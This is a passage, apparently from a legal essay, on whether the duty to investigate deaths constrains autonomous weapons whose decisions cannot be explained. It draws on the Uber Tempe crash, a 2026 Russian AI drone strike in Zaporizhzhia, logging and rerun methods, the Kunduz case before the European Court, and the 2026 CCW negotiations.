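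The employee was streaming a television show. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log recorded no interaction. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona's lax supervision of testing. As in *McCann*, much of the case against the organisation concerned decisions it had made well before the death.

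The NTSB does not decide legal liability, so its findings do not complete the Protocol's fifth task, though a prosecutor could start from the same facts. The investigators also had unusually good conditions, since the car survived, the company cooperated and they were not working under fire. They could check Uber's data on the car's motion against Volvo's separate recorders, and the two agreed, but they could not use those recorders to check how Uber's software had classified the woman.

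### The Zaporizhzhia strike

Investigators had far less to work with in Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026, a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing Russian drone, hit the wall of an apartment building there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, whom The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names as Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Most public information about the drone's software comes from one New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic examiners. Many articles repeat its findings but do not independently confirm them.

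The news site Meduza (2026) reported why examiners concluded that no operator was steering the drones. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orins, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image recognition. The stored data was unencrypted, so examiners could view images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course. They could also read code that showed what kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

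The missing antenna alone proves little. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that a drone can fly to preset coordinates with decades-old autopilot technology, and adds that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson. The second claim seems a little hasty. An earlier Russian drone, the V2U, used the same computer to match live camera images against stored terrain when GPS was jammed, so a Molniya might carry one purely to navigate. The recognition code makes the inference strong, because a drone that only navigates has no need to recognise propane tanks.

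*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, relies on a similar inference about the V2U. It also cites the drones' behaviour in battle, such as selecting targets independently and flying in coordinated groups.

Investigators need a log to establish what the software did in the last seconds of a flight, because code shows only what it could do. Meduza's list of the evidence does not include a log. According to DroneXL, the software had "most likely" chosen the propane tanks. It is also unclear how much of the evidence came from the drone that killed the three people. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators recovered unencrypted modules both from this attack and from intact test drones. Ukrainian officials showed the Times two wrecks, and Meduza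 observed that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the Times article.

The wreck could not show who ordered the strike or approved the weapon, or what earlier tests had revealed. Russia had been flying AI-guided Molniyas since May, and local air defence officials told the Times that they did not know why it was training them on petrol stations. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, believes the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so that they can fix them. If he is right, somebody in Russia may have a list of those mistakes, and any entries about drones failing to clear buildings would be important evidence of what the commanders knew. The computer does not lead investigators to those commanders, since Nvidia says it cannot track modules that other firms resell.

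Ukraine cannot determine these facts itself, but Russia could establish most of them by questioning the launch crew and reading the orders and test results. Russia may well refuse to do so, as it refused to cooperate over flight MH17, but refusing would be an ordinary breach of the duty to investigate.

The drone did not reach its target. It killed three people because it could not get round a building and because someone had sent an experimental weapon to a petrol station in a city, so even a perfect explanation of its choice of target would not account for the deaths. The acting mayor said that Russian drones hit petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July. A court considering whether hitting petrol stations was a policy would probably learn more from that figure than from the recognition software.

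### What a useful record would contain

The Tempe inquiry suggests what an armed force would need to record to investigate its own weapons equally well:

- the sensor data as the software received it, and the software's outputs from moment to moment;
- the exact version of the model and the other software, because an update can change how a weapon behaves;
- the settings, such as the permitted kinds of target, the search area and how confident the software had to be before attacking;
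- the human instructions, including who launched the weapon, on whose orders and on what intelligence;
- time stamps, so that investigators can line up what the machine did with what people knew.

The record also needs protection against tampering, since the unit that keeps it may be under suspicion. One method is to store with each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. Altering an old entry then breaks the sequence, and an outside body that holds a copy of the latest code can detect the change. This method does not guarantee that the original entries were true.

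The model version, settings and orders exist before launch, so the force can keep them at its base. An explosion or a jammed radio link mainly threatens the sensor data and outputs from the final moments. A recorder like the one Heyns proposed could preserve both if it survived, but it would add weight and cost to a drone that its makers want to keep cheap.

With a good record, investigators can rerun the decision. They would first feed the logged data into the same version of the model and check that it produces the logged output. If it doesn't, they may have the wrong model or an incomplete or falsified record. They would then change one thing at a time. For example, if they suspected that the Tempe software failed to recognise the woman because of her bicycle, they could remove the bicycle from the sensor data, repeat the run with small variations and see whether the software classified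 her as a pedestrian. If it usually did, they would have good evidence that the bicycle caused the error, even though nobody could put the model's computation into words.

Uber and Volvo both simulated the crash. Uber tested a version of its software from September 2018, six months after the crash. The NTSB reports that this version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. It also predicted that she would cross the road, which the old version could do only if it had tracked her consistently as a pedestrian. The test therefore shows that the new software would have prevented the crash, but not which change mattered most.

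Volvo simulated the emergency braking that Uber had switched off, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. The British firm Thatcham Research ran a more independent test with a real Volvo and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. After a killing by an autonomous weapon, there would be an even stronger case for having someone other than the manufacturer or the military unit run such tests.

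### The limits of model explanations

Some tools try to explain a model's output. For image recognition, they often produce a heat map highlighting the parts of the picture that supposedly influenced the output most. The map is faithful if those parts did influence the output most, but an unfaithful map can still look sensible.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested methods meant to map which parts of an image influenced a model's decision. They replaced the weights of trained models with random numbers, which destroyed what the models had learned. Some popular methods still produced similar maps, so those maps could not have depended much on what the models had learned. Other methods passed this minimal test, but passing doesn't show that a map gives the full reason for a decision.

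An explanation that misrepresents what the software reacted to could harm an investigation more than no explanation. Suppose a weapon kills a farmer and the heat map highlights the tool in his hand. A tribunal might conclude that the software mistook the tool for a rifle when it had reacted to a truck behind him. Investigators could test this by editing the tool out of the image, then the truck, and rerunning the model each time. They would have to try several edits, because an unnatural patch in the image can change the output.

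Human Rights Watch is therefore largely right that nobody can currently fully explain why a deep-learning system acts as it does. But investigators can record a model's inputs and outputs and test how the outputs depend on the inputs, which lets them establish much of what the Protocol calls for about a death. They have more trouble giving the "reasons" for targeting an individual, which the Human Rights Committee requests. Rerunning the model might show that a police robot fired because a man raised his arm, but not whether he was threatening anyone.

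### Civilian deaths that armed forces do not record

Many inquiries fail before anyone examines the software. In 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, a US air attack hit a vehicle about 300 metres from his compound. It killed two farm labourers and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat. According to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, image recognition from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it. The ground commander then called in the attack.

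The weapon in this case was not autonomous. A commander had made the decision and could explain it, and a survivor could describe the attack and name the dead. The US military still rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from a book by Katrina Manson, and the number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven assisted is still secret.

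In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm while it plans to automate more of its targeting. A force that does not record civilian casualties may never begin the post-operation assessment the Protocol calls for, and so may never open its weapons' logs.

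## Whether the duty forbids weapons that cannot be explained

Suppose an autonomous weapon has killed someone and investigators, after every test and rerun, cannot say why it picked that person. The legal steps of the argument determine whether the state has broken the law, and whether it could lawfully have used the weapon at all. Three of these steps face serious objections: that a state must investigate killings that may be unlawful (step 1), that the investigation must be capable of establishing what happened, whether it was lawful and who was responsible (step 2), and that a state may not adopt a means of killing that makes such an investigation impossible (step 5).

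### Battle and policing

Step 1 applies to fewer deaths in war than it seems to. In combat, the Minnesota Protocol calls for only a post-operation assessment unless something suggests illegality. Most deaths that autonomous weapons cause in battle would therefore never lead to an inquiry into why the weapon acted as it did, and the state would not breach its duty to investigate by being unable to explain them.

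But civilian deaths matter most to the argument, and they can trigger the full duty even in battle. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) concerned an air strike that a German officer ordered in Afghanistan during active hostilities. The Court saw no substantive conflict between what humanitarian law and the Convention require of an effective investigation, so it applied its ordinary case law, though "realistically". It had jurisdiction because the case had special features, namely that Germany alone could prosecute its soldiers for serious crimes and that both humanitarian law and German law already obliged Germany to investigate. Three of the seventeen judges thought these features were not enough to establish jurisdiction.

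A military will therefore rarely have to explain why its weapon destroyed a column of tanks, but it may well have to explain why the weapon killed a family. Police, by contrast, must investigate every death they cause. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons built to attack people could spread from armies to police forces, where their use would probably be incompatible with the rule that force is a last resort. The ICRC does not base this view on the duty to investigate.

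### Inquiries that end without an answer

Step 2 conflicts with the rule that the duty is an obligation of means. A state that secures the wreck, reads the log, questions the crew and reruns the model has met that duty, even if it still cannot explain the model's choice.

The natural reply is that a state should not be able to excuse a failed investigation by citing an obstacle it created. Unlike a murderer's decision to wear gloves, the use of a weapon that nobody can explain is the state's own choice.

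Courts can already hold a state responsible for a death it cannot explain when only the state has the evidence. In *Salman v. Turkey* (2000), Agit Salman, a taxi driver, died within about a day of his arrest by police in Adana. The authorities blamed heart disease, but they could not explain his broken breastbone and bruises. The European Court held that when events lie wholly or largely within the authorities' exclusive knowledge, as they do in custody, the authorities must provide a "satisfactory and convincing explanation". Turkey had none, so the Court held it responsible for the death. In *Akkum and Others v. Turkey* (2005), a case about a military operation, the Court extended this requirement to people found dead in an area that only the security forces controlled.

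*Salman* gives the argument limited support. The presumption settles who is responsible for the death, not whether the investigation was good enough. The Court also faulted the Turkish investigation, but chiefly because the autopsy was defective, not because the inquiry had failed to find an answer. The presumption also rests on the assumption that the authorities are withholding something they know. With an uninterpretable model, they may not know the explanation themselves, although they do hold the orders, the test results and any log.

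If a court did apply the presumption to an opaque weapon, the outcome would depend largely on what counted as an explanation. In battle, a state might satisfy the court by showing that the weapon hit an enemy position and that its commanders had taken proper precautions, without explaining the model's internal workings. After a police killing, the state would have to show that force was absolutely necessary, and the software's high confidence would not prove that. Police forces would therefore tend to lose these cases. That is a strong reason not to buy the weapon, but liability arises only after a death, and step 5 requires a prohibition that applies before anyone is killed.

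*Hanan* also offers some evidence against the reply. The agreement governing the international force in Afghanistan gave German civilian prosecutors no power to investigate there. Germany had sent its troops on those terms, yet the Court treated the lack of power as a practical constraint on the inquiry and did not fault Germany for it. The prosecutors had plenty of other material, which probably mattered.

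A more modest version of the reply works within the obligation of means. The Court says that authorities must take whatever reasonable steps they can to secure evidence. If a force knows that its drone will destroy its own memory on impact, transmitting the data or fitting a recorder beforehand is arguably such a step. Requiring this would stretch the case law a little, because the cases mostly concern what authorities do after a death. States would then have to keep records, but they would not have to use only software that people can interpret, because a state can secure records by trying but may be unable to obtain an explanation of a neural network.

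### The Kunduz air strike

*Hanan* is the closest the Court has come to judging how much investigators must learn about the choice of a target.

On 3 September 2009, insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz and killed one of the drivers. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in a river about seven kilometres from a German-led base, and the insurgents got people from nearby villages to help siphon off the fuel. An informant told the base. The commander, whom the judgment calls Colonel K., watched the sandbank on video from a surveillance aircraft until the aircraft ran low on fuel. Headquarters would send a replacement only if troops were in contact with the enemy, so at around 1 a.m. he declared that they were, although they were not. Two American F-15s arrived, and their pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the crowd. The colonel refused, and at 1.49 a.m. the jets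 dropped two 500-pound bombs on his order.

The bombs killed Abdul Hanan's sons, Abdul Bayan, who was twelve, and Nesarullah, who was eight. Nobody has established how many others died. Germany paid the families of 91 dead and eleven injured people $5,000 for each victim, without admitting liability. In *Kunduz Airstrike Before European Court of Human Rights*, Meloni (2021), who had advised Hanan in the case, put the toll at around a hundred civilians killed and injured. The German Federal Prosecutor General thought the bombs had probably killed or injured about fifty people, most of them Taliban.

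The prosecutor closed the case in April 2010, mainly because of what the colonel had believed. The war crime in question required him to have been certain that the strike would cause excessive civilian harm, and he testified that he had thought only insurgents were there. The prosecutor found this credible. It was the middle of the night, and the nearest village was at least 850 metres away. The colonel had a captain check with the informant at least seven times, and the informant, who had been reliable before, kept saying that no civilians were present. Radio recordings and the jets' infrared images fitted the colonel's account. His belief also helped make the strike lawful under humanitarian law, which ruled out a murder charge. The prosecutor added that even if the colonel should have expected several dozen civilian deaths, these would not have been out of all proportion to the military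 advantage.

The European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that this investigation was adequate. It criticised the involvement of the colonel, the subject of the inquiry, in early interviews and site visits, but thought this had not spoiled the result because nobody could have tampered with the recordings. It accepted the prosecutor's decision to close the case four days after Hanan filed his complaint, without hearing him. It also excused the failure to count the dead, normally an essential part of such an inquiry, partly because the count had no bearing on what the colonel had believed. Mehta (2021), in *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR*, found the ruling on the investigation unconvincing. The ruling is lenient, and a state defending an inquiry into an autonomous weapon would cite it.

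### If a machine had chosen the target

Replacing the F-15s with an autonomous weapon changes little at first. If the colonel had sent it to destroy the two tankers, he would have chosen the target himself, and the same calls, video and radio traffic would show why he chose it. Even if he had told it to attack any fighters it found on the sandbank, his belief that everyone there was a fighter would probably still have cleared him of the war crime. An investigator would also want to know what he had been told about the weapon's reliability.

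The case would be more difficult if the colonel had launched a weapon to patrol the whole district for hijacked vehicles, and it had found the tankers at 1.49 a.m. while he was asleep. He would have had no belief about the people on the sandbank for a prosecutor to assess. Investigators would instead ask why he had thought, at launch, that the district was safe to search in this way, what tests had shown about the weapon's mistakes, and whether anyone had warned him. The number of dead villagers would then matter a great deal as evidence of whether the weapon could tell villagers from fighters, so the Court's reason for excusing a poor count would largely no longer apply.

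The judgment's wording might cause trouble for the state, because the Court was satisfied that the prosecutor had established the "decision-making and target verification process" before the strike. If a model did all the verifying, investigators with a good log could describe the images it received, the threshold it applied and the score it gave without being able to say why the tankers passed verification. It is hard to know whether the Court would accept such an account. The judgment ties the requirement to determining whether the force was lawful, so a gap in the explanation should matter only where lawfulness depends on it.

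A defender of these weapons can object that human reasons are hidden too. The prosecutor had no direct access to the colonel's reasoning, and the colonel had already made one false declaration that night to get his aircraft. People forget, lie, and make their motives sound better afterwards. Unlike the colonel's decision, a machine's can at least be rerun with the crowd removed or the tankers moved.

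This is a good objection on factual matters, because with proper records investigators might learn more about what influenced a model than about what influenced a frightened soldier. But the colonel's testimony was both evidence of why the strike happened, which other evidence could confirm or contradict, and a description of a belief. A court can judge whether a commander honestly believed that a crowd were fighters and whether a reasonable commander would have. It cannot judge a confidence score in this way, so the legal questions have to be about the people who set the threshold and launched the weapon. An investigation can still find out what they knew.

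### Finding the facts and convicting someone

A killing can be investigated and still go unpunished, though much of the literature treats unpunished killings as uninvestigated. In *Hanan*, investigators knew who had ordered the strike, how he had reached his decision and what had killed the boys, but nobody stood trial. The Court repeated that Article 2 gives families no right to have anyone prosecuted or convicted.

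Convictions may well be rare with autonomous weapons, because international criminal law generally requires intent. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a person is normally guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, they must have meant to cause it or been aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read those words as requiring something close to certainty. A commander who uses a weapon expecting it to hit the wrong vehicle once in fifty attacks risks civilians' lives, but is normally not close to certain that any particular death will occur. Even a perfect explanation of the machine's error would not change this, and it might help the defence by showing that the error was highly unusual.

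Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in his 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons that a human can still be responsible for an engagement in which no human took part. Someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is accountable for them. So is a commander who knew or should have known about the programming and did nothing, or who learned of the crimes later and failed to hold anyone to account. This seems right for deliberate misuse, and it can help an investigator decide where to look. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, a prosecutor might do better to ask who chose a petrol station as the target, and whether that target was lawful, than why the drone hit a building on the way. Schmitt's argument is weaker when everyone acted carefully and the weapon did something nobody foresaw. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) told governments in March that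 meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

Even then the state can be responsible. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations, usually whether or not anyone is guilty of a crime. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces, which include launching a weapon. In *McCann*, for example, Britain lost even though its soldiers' honest beliefs cleared them. Step 2 requires an inquiry capable of establishing responsibility, and an inquiry that traces a death to reckless procurement or a badly chosen search area meets that requirement, even if the only defendant is a government. Some victims will still think this a poor substitute for a trial.

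### A ban or conditions on use

No judgment supports step 5, and Heyns's conditional ban covered only weapons for whose actions nobody could ever be responsible, a narrower class than weapons nobody can explain. A ban on opaque decisions might still be worth adopting as a new rule, but opacity is a poor guide to which weapons endanger civilians. A landmine is fully explainable, since it explodes when someone steps on it. A missile that uses an uninterpretable model to recognise warships in the open sea is opaque but far less likely to kill a civilian. The ban would prohibit the missile and permit the mine, unless some other rule forbade the mine.

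Conditions on use can be matched to the risk more closely than a ban can. A state could require a protected log, limit the weapon to certain targets, places and times, and refuse to field it until tests had shown how often it made mistakes. These conditions fit the obligation of means, since each is a step that a state can take. But armies drop inconvenient safeguards under pressure, and the log would be an obvious one to drop. A ban on opaque software would be no easier to police, because nobody can tell from the outside whether a drone contains it.

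The two approaches give the same result for some uses. If a force wants to fly a weapon over a city but cannot keep any record of the weapon, a logging condition forbids the flight.

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has asked for something close to step 6. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Türk wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose functioning and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The word "adequately" could still allow a model that its users understand from thorough testing, even if nobody can explain what it did in a single case.

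### Traceability and explainability in the Geneva draft

For a few weeks in 2026, states had before them a text that directly addressed opacity. A group of governmental experts had spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Paragraph 39(c) of its July draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC supported the paragraph as a way to implement the ban on indiscriminate attacks. So the paragraph's purpose, at least for the ICRC, was to help people control a weapon before and during an attack, though a traceable weapon would also help investigators.

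Delegates disagreed about what terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" meant. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Britain said on 2 September that none of the terms had a distinct legal meaning. It understood traceability as the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, its data and the decision logic behind its outputs. It considered this so close to explainability that the text could drop the latter term. Another United Nations transcript records that a speaker from Nottingham University proposed a narrower definition the next day: recording, retaining and reconstructing the weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. An opaque weapon, such as a drone with a neural network and a good flight recorder, would meet the narrower definition but might well fail the British one, which includes decision logic.

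The chair's revised draft of 3 September dropped explainability but kept the other three terms, over objections from Chile and Stop Killer Robots. Those three had also been removed by the time the experts adopted their report in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch, in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. According to the chair's later description, the text still required that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

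The drafts also covered accountability and investigation. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft from December, stated that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines and that states must ensure individual accountability through a responsible human chain of command. It also required states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that might involve violations of humanitarian law. Ukraine argued in September that this duty was already customary law and not purely a state's internal affair. According to the United Nations transcript of his presentation, the chair nevertheless cut the provision, by then apparently paragraph 46, down to what he called its essence, to avoid interfering in internal matters.

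Even the fuller version required less than the Minnesota Protocol. An internal mechanism need not be independent of the unit under suspicion, and the provision did not mention families or publication. It also did not require states to be able to explain a weapon's choice. The adopted report refers only to humanitarian law where earlier drafts referred to international law in general, so it leaves out human rights law, the source of the fullest duty to investigate.

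States then had to decide what to do with the report. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in favour of negotiating binding rules, including a majority of the Convention's parties. At a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria said that another round of mere discussion would solve nothing. The ICRC wanted negotiations in 2027. It also wanted to add to the text a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Russia replied that existing law already covers these weapons, that it had heard no convincing case for new restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how to keep humans in control. Stop Killer Robots told Edwards that only about a dozen states, including the United States, Israel and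 Russia, opposed a binding instrument.

Under the Convention's consensus rule, a dozen states are more than enough to block a proposal. When the review conference met in November, most states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording was weakened on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding.

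No treaty currently requires specifically that an autonomous weapon be explainable, so any argument that the law already forbids opaque ones has to rest on the right to life or general humanitarian law. The September deletions do not change either of those, but they make it harder to claim that states have come to accept explainability as a legal requirement, since states could not agree to keep the word in the text.
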